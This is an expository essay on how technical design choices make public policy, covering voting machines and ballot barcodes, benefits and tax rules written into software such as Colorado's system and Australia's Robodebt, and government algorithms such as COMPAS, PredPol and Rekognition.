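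The reviewers also found that none of the systems met the accessibility requirements of current law, although each had useful features for disabled voters. Counties had bought touchscreens largely for these voters and accepted weaker recounts in return, but they did not get all the access they had paid for.

In August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval for the systems and reapproved them with conditions. She limited most polling places to a single Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen, mainly for voters with disabilities, and required officials to check its paper record by hand. A state agency had made manufacturers disclose their code to independent experts and had published much of what the experts found. This disclosure was close to what a court would expect of an agency making an ordinary rule, but it came after the counties had bought the machines.

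### Whether voters notice a wrong printout

Ballot-marking devices seemed to resolve the conflict between access and recounts because they record the voter's choices on paper. But a hand count of that paper can correct the errors of a faulty or corrupted device only if voters catch them before casting their ballots.

Matthew Bernhard and colleagues tested whether voters notice when a machine prints the wrong choice in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020). They set up a mock polling place in Michigan with real voting machines, modified so that each printout contained one wrong choice, and recruited 241 people to vote. Among participants given no special prompting, only 40 percent looked over their printouts at all, and 6.6 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong. More people caught the error when poll workers asked them to review the printout,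 or when they had a written list of the candidates they were to vote for.

A low rate of complaints makes an attack hard to recognise. Suppose 100,000 people vote and a corrupted device switches 1,000 votes from one candidate to the other, which moves the margin by 2,000. If 6.6 percent of the affected voters reported the error, about 66 people would complain. Poll workers would probably give them fresh ballots and assume they had touched the wrong name. Even if officials suspected the device, they could not recover the other 934 votes, because the printouts would match the false count.

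Participants in the Michigan experiment were not casting real votes, so they may have been less careful than they would be in an election. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020), by Philip Kortum, Michael Byrne and Julie Whitmore, also reports more encouraging results about voters' ability to notice changes. About three quarters of the participants who examined an altered printout found the change, but most did not examine theirs. Observers from the University of Georgia found that about half of the voters they watched in November 2020 looked at their printouts for at least a second, and a fifth for more than five seconds. A voter who only glances at a printout might notice the wrong candidate for president, but is unlikely to notice a wrong vote for a judge near the bottom.

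No one has shown that such an attack has changed an American election. The experiments are still a good reason to let most people mark paper by hand and keep ballot-marking devices for those who want them. Some disability advocates dislike that arrangement because they fear poll workers will neglect a machine that few people use. They also fear that if only one or two people use it, its distinctive printouts will reveal how they voted.

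### Which part of the ballot is the vote

When a printed ballot includes a barcode, the voter can read the names, but the scanner may read only the barcode, and she has no practical way to tell whether the two match. Votebeat (2025), a news organisation that covers elections, reports that counties with such systems find them faster and more efficient, with no loss of accuracy. It also notes that many scanners can read filled-in ovals or printed text instead.

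The Help America Vote Act requires each state to define what counts as a vote, and a state can define it differently for different purposes. In Georgia, scanners read a QR code on the ballot for the official count, while auditors read the candidates' names. The choice between the code and the names makes no difference as long as they match.

In November 2023, voters in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, were deciding separately whether to keep two judges. If someone voted yes on one judge and no on the other, the printout showed those answers the wrong way round. Officials and the manufacturer said that the machines had still recorded the votes correctly and that only the text was wrong. A rule that always favoured the text would therefore have reversed these votes. But voters noticed the problem by reading the text. The sensible rule is to treat the readable text as the vote unless there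 is good evidence that it is wrong, because it is the only record of the vote that a voter can check.

Audits can correct a wrong result caused by barcodes that disagree with the printed text. In a risk-limiting audit, people examine a random sample of paper ballots and enlarge the sample if it does not support the reported result strongly enough. If the reported winner lost according to the paper ballots, the audit has a known minimum chance, such as 95 percent, of leading to a full hand count that corrects the result. But if a device prints the wrong name and the voter does not notice, the audit cannot detect the error, because it relies on the printed text as the record of the voter's choice. Banning barcodes does not solve that problem either.

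### Federal guidelines and the executive order

The United States has a public procedure for setting technical guidelines for voting machines, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Executive Order 14248* (2025). When the Election Assistance Commission amends its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, a technical committee makes recommendations, two advisory boards get at least 90 days to review the draft, and the public can comment before the commissioners vote. Three of the four commissioners must agree. Accredited laboratories then test machines against the guidelines. Federal law does not require states to use certified machines, but some states require it.

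The current version of the guidelines, adopted in 2021, closed the gap left by the 2002 Act. It requires certified systems to be software independent, meaning that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. In practice, this means paper records that voters can check. The guidelines also allow cryptographic methods, but the Congressional Research Service found no systems on the market that use them.

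New guidelines take a long time to reach polling places. The first system passed under the 2021 version in July 2025, and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) lists only four that have passed. Manufacturers can still get modified versions of older systems certified, and the commission's list of all certified systems includes one that passed in November 2025 under guidelines from 2005. Seats on the technical committee have also been hard to fill. In April 2026 the EAC Standards Board (2026), an advisory body of state and local election officials, complained that appointment problems had left it without full representation on the committee for several years.

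In a March 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump tried to get a faster result by directing the commission to amend the guidelines so that voting systems would not count votes from barcodes or QR codes, except where voters with disabilities needed them. He also directed it to review existing certifications and rescind those based on earlier standards. Votebeat (2025) described an election official who worried about millions of dollars' worth of certified equipment that he could not easily replace.

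According to the Congressional Research Service, the commission responded that the guidelines already contained the barcode rule. Only electronic devices can print these codes, and all such devices must meet the accessibility requirements. The commission proposed to make this explicit in a new draft. On that reading, the exception for disabled voters could cover every barcode device, including those that all voters in a county use, and the ban would change very little. The technical committee postponed its vote on the draft in July 2025.

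Washington and Oregon challenged the order. In *State of Washington et al. v. Donald Trump et al* (2026), Judge John Chun of the federal district court in Seattle held that the Constitution gives power over federal elections to Congress and the states, and that Congress had set a procedure for changing the guidelines. He ruled that the president could not dictate the outcome of a process that required notice and comment, expert advice and a vote by a bipartisan commission. Votebeat's *New federal ruling is latest defeat to Trump administration's election agenda* (2026) reports that Chun limited some of his other remedies to the two states, but barred the commission from making the barcode change at all.

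Chun said the case was not about which ways of running elections are better. His ruling protects the procedure for making that choice, and Congress could still ban barcodes by statute. The government appealed in March 2026. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Election Executive Order* shows that the appeals court put the case on hold in May until the district court finishes with the remaining claims.

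### Georgia's ban on counting from QR codes

Georgia's legislature had banned the codes before Trump's order. Under a 2024 law, the state had to stop counting votes from QR codes by 1 July 2026. But the law gave counties neither money nor a clear plan, as the ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, points out. Legislators then ended their regular session in 2026 without paying for a replacement or moving the deadline, as Kallis (2026) reported in *Could the Legislature be back for a second session this year?*

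Governor Brian Kemp called a special session. *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026) reports that one Republican legislator warned that counties might otherwise have to count every vote by hand in November. Research has found hand counts slower, costlier and more prone to error. The House voted 94 to 79 to delay the ban, according to WABE's *Georgia legislature closes out special session with bill to delay ban* (2026), and Kemp signed the bill on 25 June. The ban now takes effect in January 2028. As part of the deal, legislators required hand recounts in very close races for some state offices, but exempted federal races.

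In November 2026, Georgians voted on machines whose counting method their legislature had voted to abolish. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that the state then ran a record 20 risk-limiting audits, for which state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to generate a random number. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that officials counted more than a million ballots by hand. This is good evidence that the scanners correctly counted the votes shown on the paper ballots.

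The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) reported that an earlier check, after the June runoff, found errors only with hand-marked ballots. Scanners have more trouble reading pen marks than print. But this kind of check can find only errors in reading a ballot, so a ballot would have passed even if a device had printed a name the voter did not choose.

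### How the public learned of these choices

The public debate over paperless machines began in earnest in 2003, after Georgia had installed touchscreens statewide and while other states were preparing to buy them. The activist Bev Harris had found Diebold's source code on an unprotected internet server. Tadayoshi Kohno and colleagues analysed it in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (2004) and showed that a voter could make her own smart card and vote repeatedly. Diebold replied that the researchers had studied old code without considering the safeguards of a real election. Still, the public got its first good look at how the machines worked because Diebold had failed to protect its trade secret. Congress repeatedly failed to pass bills requiring a paper record that voters could check, but many states adopted the requirement themselves, including Florida in 2007, after the trouble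 in Sarasota.

Georgia handled its next purchase more openly. A state commission held public meetings in 2018 and 2019 on replacing the old touchscreens. The commission's only computer scientist, Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech, argued for ballots marked by hand. Most members preferred ballot-marking devices, and the legislature approved them in 2019 after debating the question. The same year, Colorado's secretary of state announced that the state would stop counting votes from QR codes, so the risks were public before Georgia's new machines came into general use in 2020. Mulligan and Bamberger's complaint about missing expertise applies less here, since legislators heard the experts and chose the devices anyway.

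The codes became a national issue after Trump lost Georgia in 2020 and claimed, without evidence, that voting machines had deleted or switched votes. Officials then counted about five million ballots by hand from the readable text and confirmed that he had lost. His claims drew far more attention to the machines than the computer scientists had, but that attention was on a fraud that had not happened. The codes gained little political visibility, since many Georgians learned to distrust them without learning that an audit can check the codes but only the voter can check the names.

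Georgia's legislators have until 2028 to choose a new system. Groves (2026) reports in *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028* that they may keep touchscreens. Devices that print ballots without codes would comply with the state's ban on codes, but most voters may still not read the printout.

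## Benefits and tax law rewritten as software

The Help America Vote Act left a major decision to whoever chose the voting machines. Laws on benefits and taxes usually go into more detail. Legislatures and agencies set out who qualifies, for how much and with what exceptions, and programmers translate these rules into code. The programmers are not supposed to change the policy, but they can do so without anyone noticing, because few people who know a benefits manual well can also read code.

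### How translation can change a rule

Code can contradict the rule it is supposed to apply. Colorado's benefits software, for example, denied Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) to patients with breast or cervical cancer because it applied income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Anyone could have seen the mistake by comparing the program with the law, whatever they thought about who deserves public health insurance.

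In other cases the rule is vague and the programmer has to settle its meaning. A caseworker can leave a vague phrase undefined until a difficult case arrives, but a programmer has to define it before the system can run. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives an example from the Dutch student grant system, whose designers turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm using an interpretation that an administrative court did not accept. Designers who make such choices do the work of a senior official or a judge until a court rules, and a program that keeps a rejected interpretation after the ruling contradicts the law.

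Even code that follows the rules can take away an official's discretion. Dutch grants officers once decided how much each student should get. By the early 1980s, a computer proposed the decision and the officer could accept or reject it. The officers were still formally responsible, but in practice they merely pressed a button to accept, according to Bovens and Zouridis.

One program can contradict the law, settle what the law leaves vague, and remove an official's discretion, but these problems need different remedies. A programmer can fix a contradiction by making the program follow the law more closely. Where the law is vague, somebody must first decide what it means. Following the law more closely also won't restore an official's discretion, since the program may already follow it exactly.

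### Colorado's wrong rules

The American law professor Danielle Citron made the Colorado case well known in *Technological Due Process* (2008). In September 2004, the state began using the Colorado Benefits Management System to decide who could receive Medicaid, food stamps and other help. Citron reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it by April 2007. Besides the limits that shut out cancer patients, one rule violated Colorado law by cutting off food stamps for people with past drug problems. The system also made caseworkers ask food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, which no law required.

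The figure of 900 is the number of rules, some of which may have affected almost nobody, while others affected everyone in a large group. Citron found that the system had made hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations. Not all of these came from mistranslated rules, since a correct program also gives wrong answers when its data are wrong.

Citron and Ryan Calo later wrote in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that programmers embedded wrong rules in benefits systems more often through mistake or inattention than on purpose. According to Mulligan and Bamberger's summary of her earlier article, Citron thought programmers often lacked knowledge of the policy and preferred yes-or-no questions, which are easy to code. A rule with six exceptions is tedious to program and test, so a programmer may be tempted to leave some out.

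Citron argues that two legal protections work poorly for such systems. Most rules that an American agency makes for everybody must go through notice and comment. Before an individual loses a benefit such as welfare, due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, generally entitles her to an explanation and a hearing. A programmer who changes a rule while translating it into code in effect makes a new rule for everybody without notice and comment. A person who loses her food stamps as a result can ask for a hearing, but the agency's letter may not give the real reason, and her caseworker may not know it. Citron also worries that officials at hearings will trust the computer too readily.

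A single moderately complex application could take county workers through 80 screens, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), and they had to copy data by hand from one part of the system to another. In 2008 Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million because of errors in processing food stamps.

### From front-line officials to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis wrote about the Netherlands before the Colorado system existed, and most of the software they describe worked. They start from political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, a public employee who deals with people directly and has substantial discretion over what those people get. Lipsky argued that such employees make policy through their daily decisions, whatever the legislature has written. Bovens and Zouridis argue that in large agencies that handle thousands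 of similar cases, this power has moved to the people who design the computer systems.

The Dutch student grants office automated its decisions in stages. In the mid-1960s it bought computers to store files and print decisions. Printed decisions needed standard categories, so officers had to sort their cases into them. The office then knew exactly what information it needed from each student and could standardise its questions too. Programmers had at first fitted the computer to the law, but in 1986 legislators passed a law that suited the computer, a new Student Finance Act that laid down the assessment process in elaborate detail. Clerks then typed in the students' forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

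Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge could consider why the driver had been in a hurry. Then the Netherlands moved ordinary traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a central computer system to handle the fines. Cameras now photograph the number plate, and the system sends a fixed fine. Under the old system, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign was missing might get a lower fine, but Bovens and Zouridis report that the new law did not allow this. At first, the collection agency did not print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

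The two histories differ in what removed the discretion. The grants officers had lost most of their discretion to the computer before the 1986 Act confirmed the change, whereas drivers lost the chance to plead excuses because the law changed at the same time as the software. The speeding case is easier to defend, since voters could in principle blame their representatives for it. But Bovens and Zouridis add that in neither case did anyone explicitly debate whether the transformation was desirable, as politicians approved new regulations and new computers one after another.

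They see the designers, the legal staff who work with them and IT experts as the new street-level bureaucrats. These people decide how to define a vague term or whether to link one agency's records to another's. If the grants office takes its income figures from the tax office, for instance, sharing one definition of income is efficient, but the two laws may have had different purposes. A designer who picks the wrong definition affects every student without meeting any of them, whereas a grants officer who misjudged a family's income affected only one.

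Bovens and Zouridis acknowledge that their account applies best to laws with an if-then structure, and they leave open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or policing.

### Policy in the American tax agency's software

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, sends proposed written instructions for staff to its other divisions, which check for conflicts with their own rules, and to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers and reports to Congress. The IRS then publishes the instructions that the law requires it to disclose.

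The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *2010 Annual Report to Congress* (2010) found that policies programmed into IRS software did not go through the review that applies to written guidance for staff. Its main example was the Reasonable Cause Assistant, a program that helps employees decide whether to cancel a penalty. The law excuses many late taxpayers who had "reasonable cause", a phrase that leaves much to judgment. If an IRS manager had written a memo defining the phrase for all staff, the advocate's office could have objected to it. But nobody outside the project had to approve the questions and answers that the agency put into the program. The report found that employees relied on the program too much, which led to inaccurate decisions.

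The IRS said that some of this was internal enforcement policy. It has a reasonable case for keeping part of that policy secret. If it published how large a discrepancy on a tax return has to be before the computer flags it, people could cheat by slightly less. But few people could exploit a clear account of what counts as a good excuse for filing late. The need for secrecy also does not explain why the advocate's staff, who already reviewed unpublished instructions, could not review the programs.

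The full report, by the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2010), describes a related problem with cancelled debts. When a bank forgives a debt, it reports the amount to the IRS, and the borrower usually has to count it as income. The law makes an exception for people who are insolvent, meaning they owe more than they own. The IRS's matching program compared the banks' forms with tax returns and could send a notice proposing more tax, but it had no data on what people owned. The IRS answered that it could not determine insolvency from the information it had, and that it explained in the notice how to claim the exception. Insolvent people therefore had to know about the exception and prove that they qualified.

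The advocate thought the IRS needed automation. She wanted the agency to put programmed policies through the same review as written ones, publish those it was legally required to, and build systems that improved in response to their errors.

### Robodebt

Programmers can also build exactly what officials ask for and still produce a system that breaks the law. This happened in Australia with the scheme later known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019.

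Australians who receive unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every two weeks, and the law reduces each payment according to what they earned in those two weeks. The tax office had only totals for longer periods, usually a year. The Department of Human Services compared these totals with what people had reported to find those it had overpaid. When the figures differed, it asked people to explain. If they did not supply details such as old payslips, the department spread their income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

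In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, earning nothing. Averaging divides her annual earnings of A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing.

Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. She earned nothing in the 13 fortnights she received it, so she was entitled to the full A$7,800 she was paid. Averaging puts her earnings at A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit by half of A$800, to A$200. The department therefore appears to have overpaid her by A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for A$5,200 that she does not owe.

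Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but it works badly for people with casual or seasonal jobs, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of the year. Officials had used averaging before, but they checked cases by hand and could ask employers for records. The online system the department introduced in 2016 left most of this checking to recipients, some of whom had to look for payslips several years old.

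In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, and it stopped relying on averages alone. The court later found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Some of these people may have owed money, but averaging could not show how much.

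A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. She also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Scott Morrison, the responsible minister, received early advice that the plan would need new legislation, but the 2015 cabinet proposal left this out. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies.

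Robodebt's code also contradicted the law, but in a different way from Colorado's. Officials had put the unlawful step into the specification, so a tester who compared the program with its specification would have found that it worked. Parliament could have debated a bill to allow income averaging, and members would probably have asked how it would affect people with irregular work. Without a bill, the change could look like a more efficient way to enforce the existing law.

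The government agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts, and a class-action settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million. Evidence from the royal commission about what officials had known led the claimants to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million.

### What software does better

The officials replaced by software were not always fair. In the old Dutch grants office, Bovens and Zouridis report, a girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A program that doesn't record sewing skills or car ownership can't base a grant on them, and it treats students with the same recorded circumstances alike.

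Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on comparable agencies by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions were legally much better when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. This suggests that adding an official to check the computer may not help if she has no time or reason to disagree with it. However, legal quality here means applying the rules correctly, and by that standard the fine given to the Dutch driver who passed a missing sign was correct.

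Software is also easier to correct, at least in principle. When a program has a rule wrong, a programmer can correct it for everyone at once, and the agency can search its records for people who lost money. When caseworkers misunderstand a rule, the agency has to retrain all of them, and some will go on making the mistake. But a software error does more harm while it lasts, because it affects everyone the program handles, while a biased caseworker affects only her own clients. Whether software is better overall therefore depends heavily on how soon somebody finds the error and whether the agency is willing to fix it.

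From 2017, members of the Australian tribunal that hears benefits appeals ruled in individual cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings for the people concerned and did not appeal, although an appeal would have tested the law more publicly. It kept averaging other recipients' income for more than two years.

Colorado has had more trouble finding and fixing its errors. Sixteen years after the launch, the Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020), an antipoverty group, reported that the system was still using out-of-date financial information and giving people the wrong deadlines. The state has paid the consulting firm Deloitte $30 million to $50 million a year since 2018 to maintain and update it, according to the group's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). In 2026 the General Assembly passed a law calling for a redesign by July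 2028 that replaces the existing technology and keeps the state in charge of its direction.

Still, Colorado's wrong rules were written down, so a lawyer and a programmer could compare each of them with the statute. That would be much harder with a system that works out its own rules from past cases. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues describe a state agency that claims its AI system taught itself all of the state's eligibility rules.

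## Machine-learning systems bought by governments

Machine-learning software derives rules from patterns in past cases. An agency that wants to detect benefit fraud might supply 50,000 old claims, each marked as honest or fraudulent. The software looks for the combination of details that best separates the two groups, then uses it to score new claims. Nobody writes the formula, but people decide what it predicts, which records it uses, and what happens to someone with a high score.

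In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger argue that agencies usually leave these decisions to the vendor because of a "procurement mindset". They buy a predictive system as if it were equipment for a job already defined, without asking whether they agree with the vendor about which mistakes matter most. This is partly a realistic response to their own limits, since few agency staff could assess the code even if the vendor disclosed it. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* explains that Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat only some software purchases as policymaking, and offer a test from administrative law for deciding which ones.

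Their main evidence that agencies know little about these systems comes from the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how developers had built it. The county's program estimates the risk to children reported to a child-abuse hotline. Only one of the 16 courts asked about a risk-assessment tool other than COMPAS provided any information.

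The low response rate mainly shows how little the public can find out. An agency that refuses a request may still understand its software, and most of the courts said that the law exempted them from answering. The documents that agencies did release are better evidence of the agencies' ignorance. They showed that most agencies had no access to the algorithm, and that most had no record of what problem it was supposed to solve or how to measure success.

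### Food stamps and East African grocers

Mulligan and Bamberger describe five kinds of design choice that can set policy. The first is what a system should optimise. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture was using software to look for fraud in records of the debit cards on which people receive food stamps. Some shopkeepers commit fraud by giving customers cash for their benefits and recording a fake sale. Based on the software's findings, the department barred several grocery stores that served mostly Muslim East African customers from accepting food stamps.

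The software had found large purchases made minutes apart, sales for whole-dollar amounts, and households that made several unusually big purchases in a month. The department told the shops that such sales did not fit their small size and lack of shopping carts. The journalist Florangela Davila found innocent explanations for these patterns. East African women often shopped in groups of two or three. Many families lacked transport, so they made few trips and bought a lot on each one, sometimes spending $150 on a whole goat to freeze. Customers also ordered halal meat by the dollar instead of by the pound, which produced the whole-dollar amounts.

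The software's designers had assumed that honest customers everywhere shop in roughly the same way. Mulligan and Bamberger consider it a policy decision whether to use one model for everybody or separate models for different groups. Separate models have a drawback too, because the department would have to sort shops by their customers' religion or national origin. It could instead have kept the single model and sent an investigator to talk to customers before barring a shop, but this would have taken more staff time and slowed action against real fraud.

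### Arrests as a substitute for crimes

The second choice is the target variable, the measurable outcome that developers train a system to predict. Courts and prisons want to know who will commit another crime, but nobody has a complete record of crimes, so developers of risk tools generally use new arrests as the target.

Arrests depend on where the police look as well as on what people do. In a hypothetical example, 100 people return from prison to each of two neighbourhoods, and 30 in each commit another crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood more heavily and arrest 15 of the 30 there, but only 6 of the 30 in the second. Software trained on these arrests will rate people from the first neighbourhood as two and a half times as risky, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. Checking its predictions against later arrests will not expose the mistake if the police keep patrolling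 the same way.

In the United States, police have historically patrolled Black neighbourhoods more heavily than white ones, so risk scores based on arrests can carry past discrimination forward. A developer could use convictions instead, which require more proof, but these come later and miss more crimes. Counting only arrests for violent crime would probably reduce the effect of patrols, but it would leave fewer cases to learn from. An agency might reasonably choose any of these measures, but if the vendor has already picked one, the vendor has decided what the government means by "risk".

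### Crimes as earthquakes

Developers also choose a model, the general form of the relationship that the software looks for. PredPol, a program that told police where to patrol, used one from the study of earthquakes. Dozens of American police departments adopted it without a public process, according to Mulligan and Bamberger. The model assumes that each place has a background rate of crime and that each crime temporarily raises the rate nearby, as an earthquake causes aftershocks:

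expected rate = background rate + boosts from recent crimes

The boost from each burglary shrinks over time. Suppose a block has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day. A burglary yesterday adds 0.03 and another two weeks ago adds 0.005, for a total of 0.045. The software will send officers there before sending them to a block with a background rate of 0.02 but no recent burglaries.

The comparison with earthquakes has some basis, since burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded. Mulligan and Bamberger object that crimes need not resemble earthquakes in other ways. An assault may not be followed by the same pattern of further crimes as a burglary, and the effects may not fade steadily with distance. Crime data are also less complete, because police miss crimes that victims are afraid or ashamed to report, while a seismometer records an earthquake whether or not anybody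 reports it.

Tests of the program gave mixed results. In trials in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, published in 2015, George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded PredPol, found that the model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 of the program's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than one in 200 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Burglaries are rare on any one block on a given day, so a low hit rate does not prove that the police could have done better without the program. To find out, Plainfield needed to compare the program's predictions with those of its own analysts, which it could have done before relying on the program.

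### Whose records the software uses

The software looks for patterns in past cases, called training data, and the choice of those cases affects who gets an accurate score. In 2007 the psychologists Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden reviewed COMPAS for California's prison system. Its developers had derived some of its formulas from data on people on probation in New York, and Skeem and Eno Louden could not tell whether these formulas would work for California's prisoners and parolees, many of whom had committed more serious crimes.

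The available California data also left out eight groups of prisoners who might have had greater needs, including some with mental health problems and some whom the state had picked for drug treatment. Much of the information came from the prisoners, with no safeguard against their exaggerating or hiding problems. Skeem and Eno Louden advised the state not to use COMPAS for decisions about individuals.

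An agency can check whether a formula developed elsewhere works on its own population by comparing local people's scores with what those people later did, which researchers call local validation. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012, but the state had not completed such a study when its supreme court decided the Loomis case in 2016.

### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the trial judge received a background report with three COMPAS scores, which rated Loomis a high risk for misconduct before trial, for any new crime, and for violent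 crime.

The report warned that officials should not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores should help determine the sentence. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and risk tools that suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

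Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the judge had violated his right to due process because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept its formula secret, and because the scores described groups rather than him and took gender into account. He could check his answers to the questions behind the score, such as how many times the police had arrested him, but he could not find out how much each answer counted.

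The two sides disagreed about how the software used gender. Loomis contended that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the software scored men and women the same way, then compared each person with a "norming" group of the same sex.

These methods can have opposite effects. Suppose a man and a woman both have a raw score of 40, and men's raw scores are usually higher. If the software adds points for being male, the man gets the higher risk score. If it ranks each person against others of the same sex, 40 might put the woman in the top fifth of women and the man in the middle of men, so she gets the higher risk score. The feature Loomis objected to may therefore have lowered his score. Northpointe's user guide lists separate comparison groups for men and women, which gives some support to the state's account, but no court established which account was right.

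The Wisconsin Supreme Court still held that using gender made COMPAS more accurate and so benefited defendants as well as the justice system. Its reasoning is plausible for risk tools in general. Men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignores sex will tend to overstate women's risk and understate men's. But the judges did not know how COMPAS used gender, so they could not check whether it made the tool more accurate.

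Accuracy would not settle the constitutional question. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, although the state had statistics on young men's drinking and driving. That case concerned equal protection, the constitutional limit on treating groups differently. The Wisconsin court did not rule on equal protection because Loomis had not raised it.

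Loomis lost his case. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the sentence had the judge not mentioned the scores. The case is therefore weak evidence that COMPAS sent him to prison, but much better evidence of how little the courts could learn about software that judges across the state were consulting.

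Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the program's history and accuracy, but the court refused without explanation. Abrahamson thought the court could have read the brief while bearing in mind that the company wanted to sell its product.

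The court allowed judges to keep considering the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. A judge may use a score to help assess whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision, as long as the score does not determine the answer. This distinction may be hard to apply, because an offender who cannot safely live in the community will usually go to prison.

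The court also required background reports to carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest the tool may rate too many minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that judges have the expertise to use such warnings. A judge who learns that no local study exists still does not know whether a given score is too high or too low.

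Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. The federal government advised against it, partly because of the uncertainty about gender. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017) summarises the government's other reasons: the state court had approved only narrow uses of the scores, Loomis would have received the same sentence anyway, and, in the government's view, the judge had not relied on undisclosed information. The government thought risk scores might deserve the Court's attention in a later case. The Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017.

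### Default settings and the cost of disagreeing

The last of the five choices is how staff work with a system's output. Amazon sold police a face-matching program, Rekognition, that compares a photograph with a database and reports matches whose similarity score exceeds a threshold, set by default to 80 percent. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used that default to compare members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs. The program wrongly matched 28 members, about 5 percent, and a disproportionate number of them were Black or Latino.

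Amazon's manual recommended a threshold of 99 percent for many police uses, so the company could fairly say that the test did not follow its advice. But a police department that kept the program's default setting would also have used 80 percent. That default might suit someone sorting family photographs, for whom a wrong match is harmless.

Governments can also pressure officials to follow a score. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a New Jersey law on pretrial release that requires judges to give reasons if they depart from a risk assessment's recommendation. Explaining takes time, and a judge who releases someone against the recommendation may be blamed if that person then commits a crime. Requiring reasons is normally good practice, but this law requires them only from judges who disagree with the recommendation. Abrahamson's proposal in the Loomis case was more even-handed because it would have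 required every judge who considered a score to discuss its strengths and weaknesses on the record, including judges who followed it.

### An invented example of a threshold

A benefits agency faces the same kind of choice as Rekognition's users. Suppose it receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It has bought software that gives every claim a score, and it must decide how high a score should trigger an investigation. The agency is considering two cutoffs:

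| | Lower cutoff | Higher cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 500 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 500 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 4,950 | 990 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 14% | 34% |
| Share of all claims classified correctly | 94.85% | 98.51% |

Accuracy is a poor reason to choose the higher cutoff, even though it classifies more claims correctly. The agency would achieve the highest accuracy, 99 percent, by flagging nobody, because it would be right about the 99,000 honest claims and wrong only about the 1,000 frauds.

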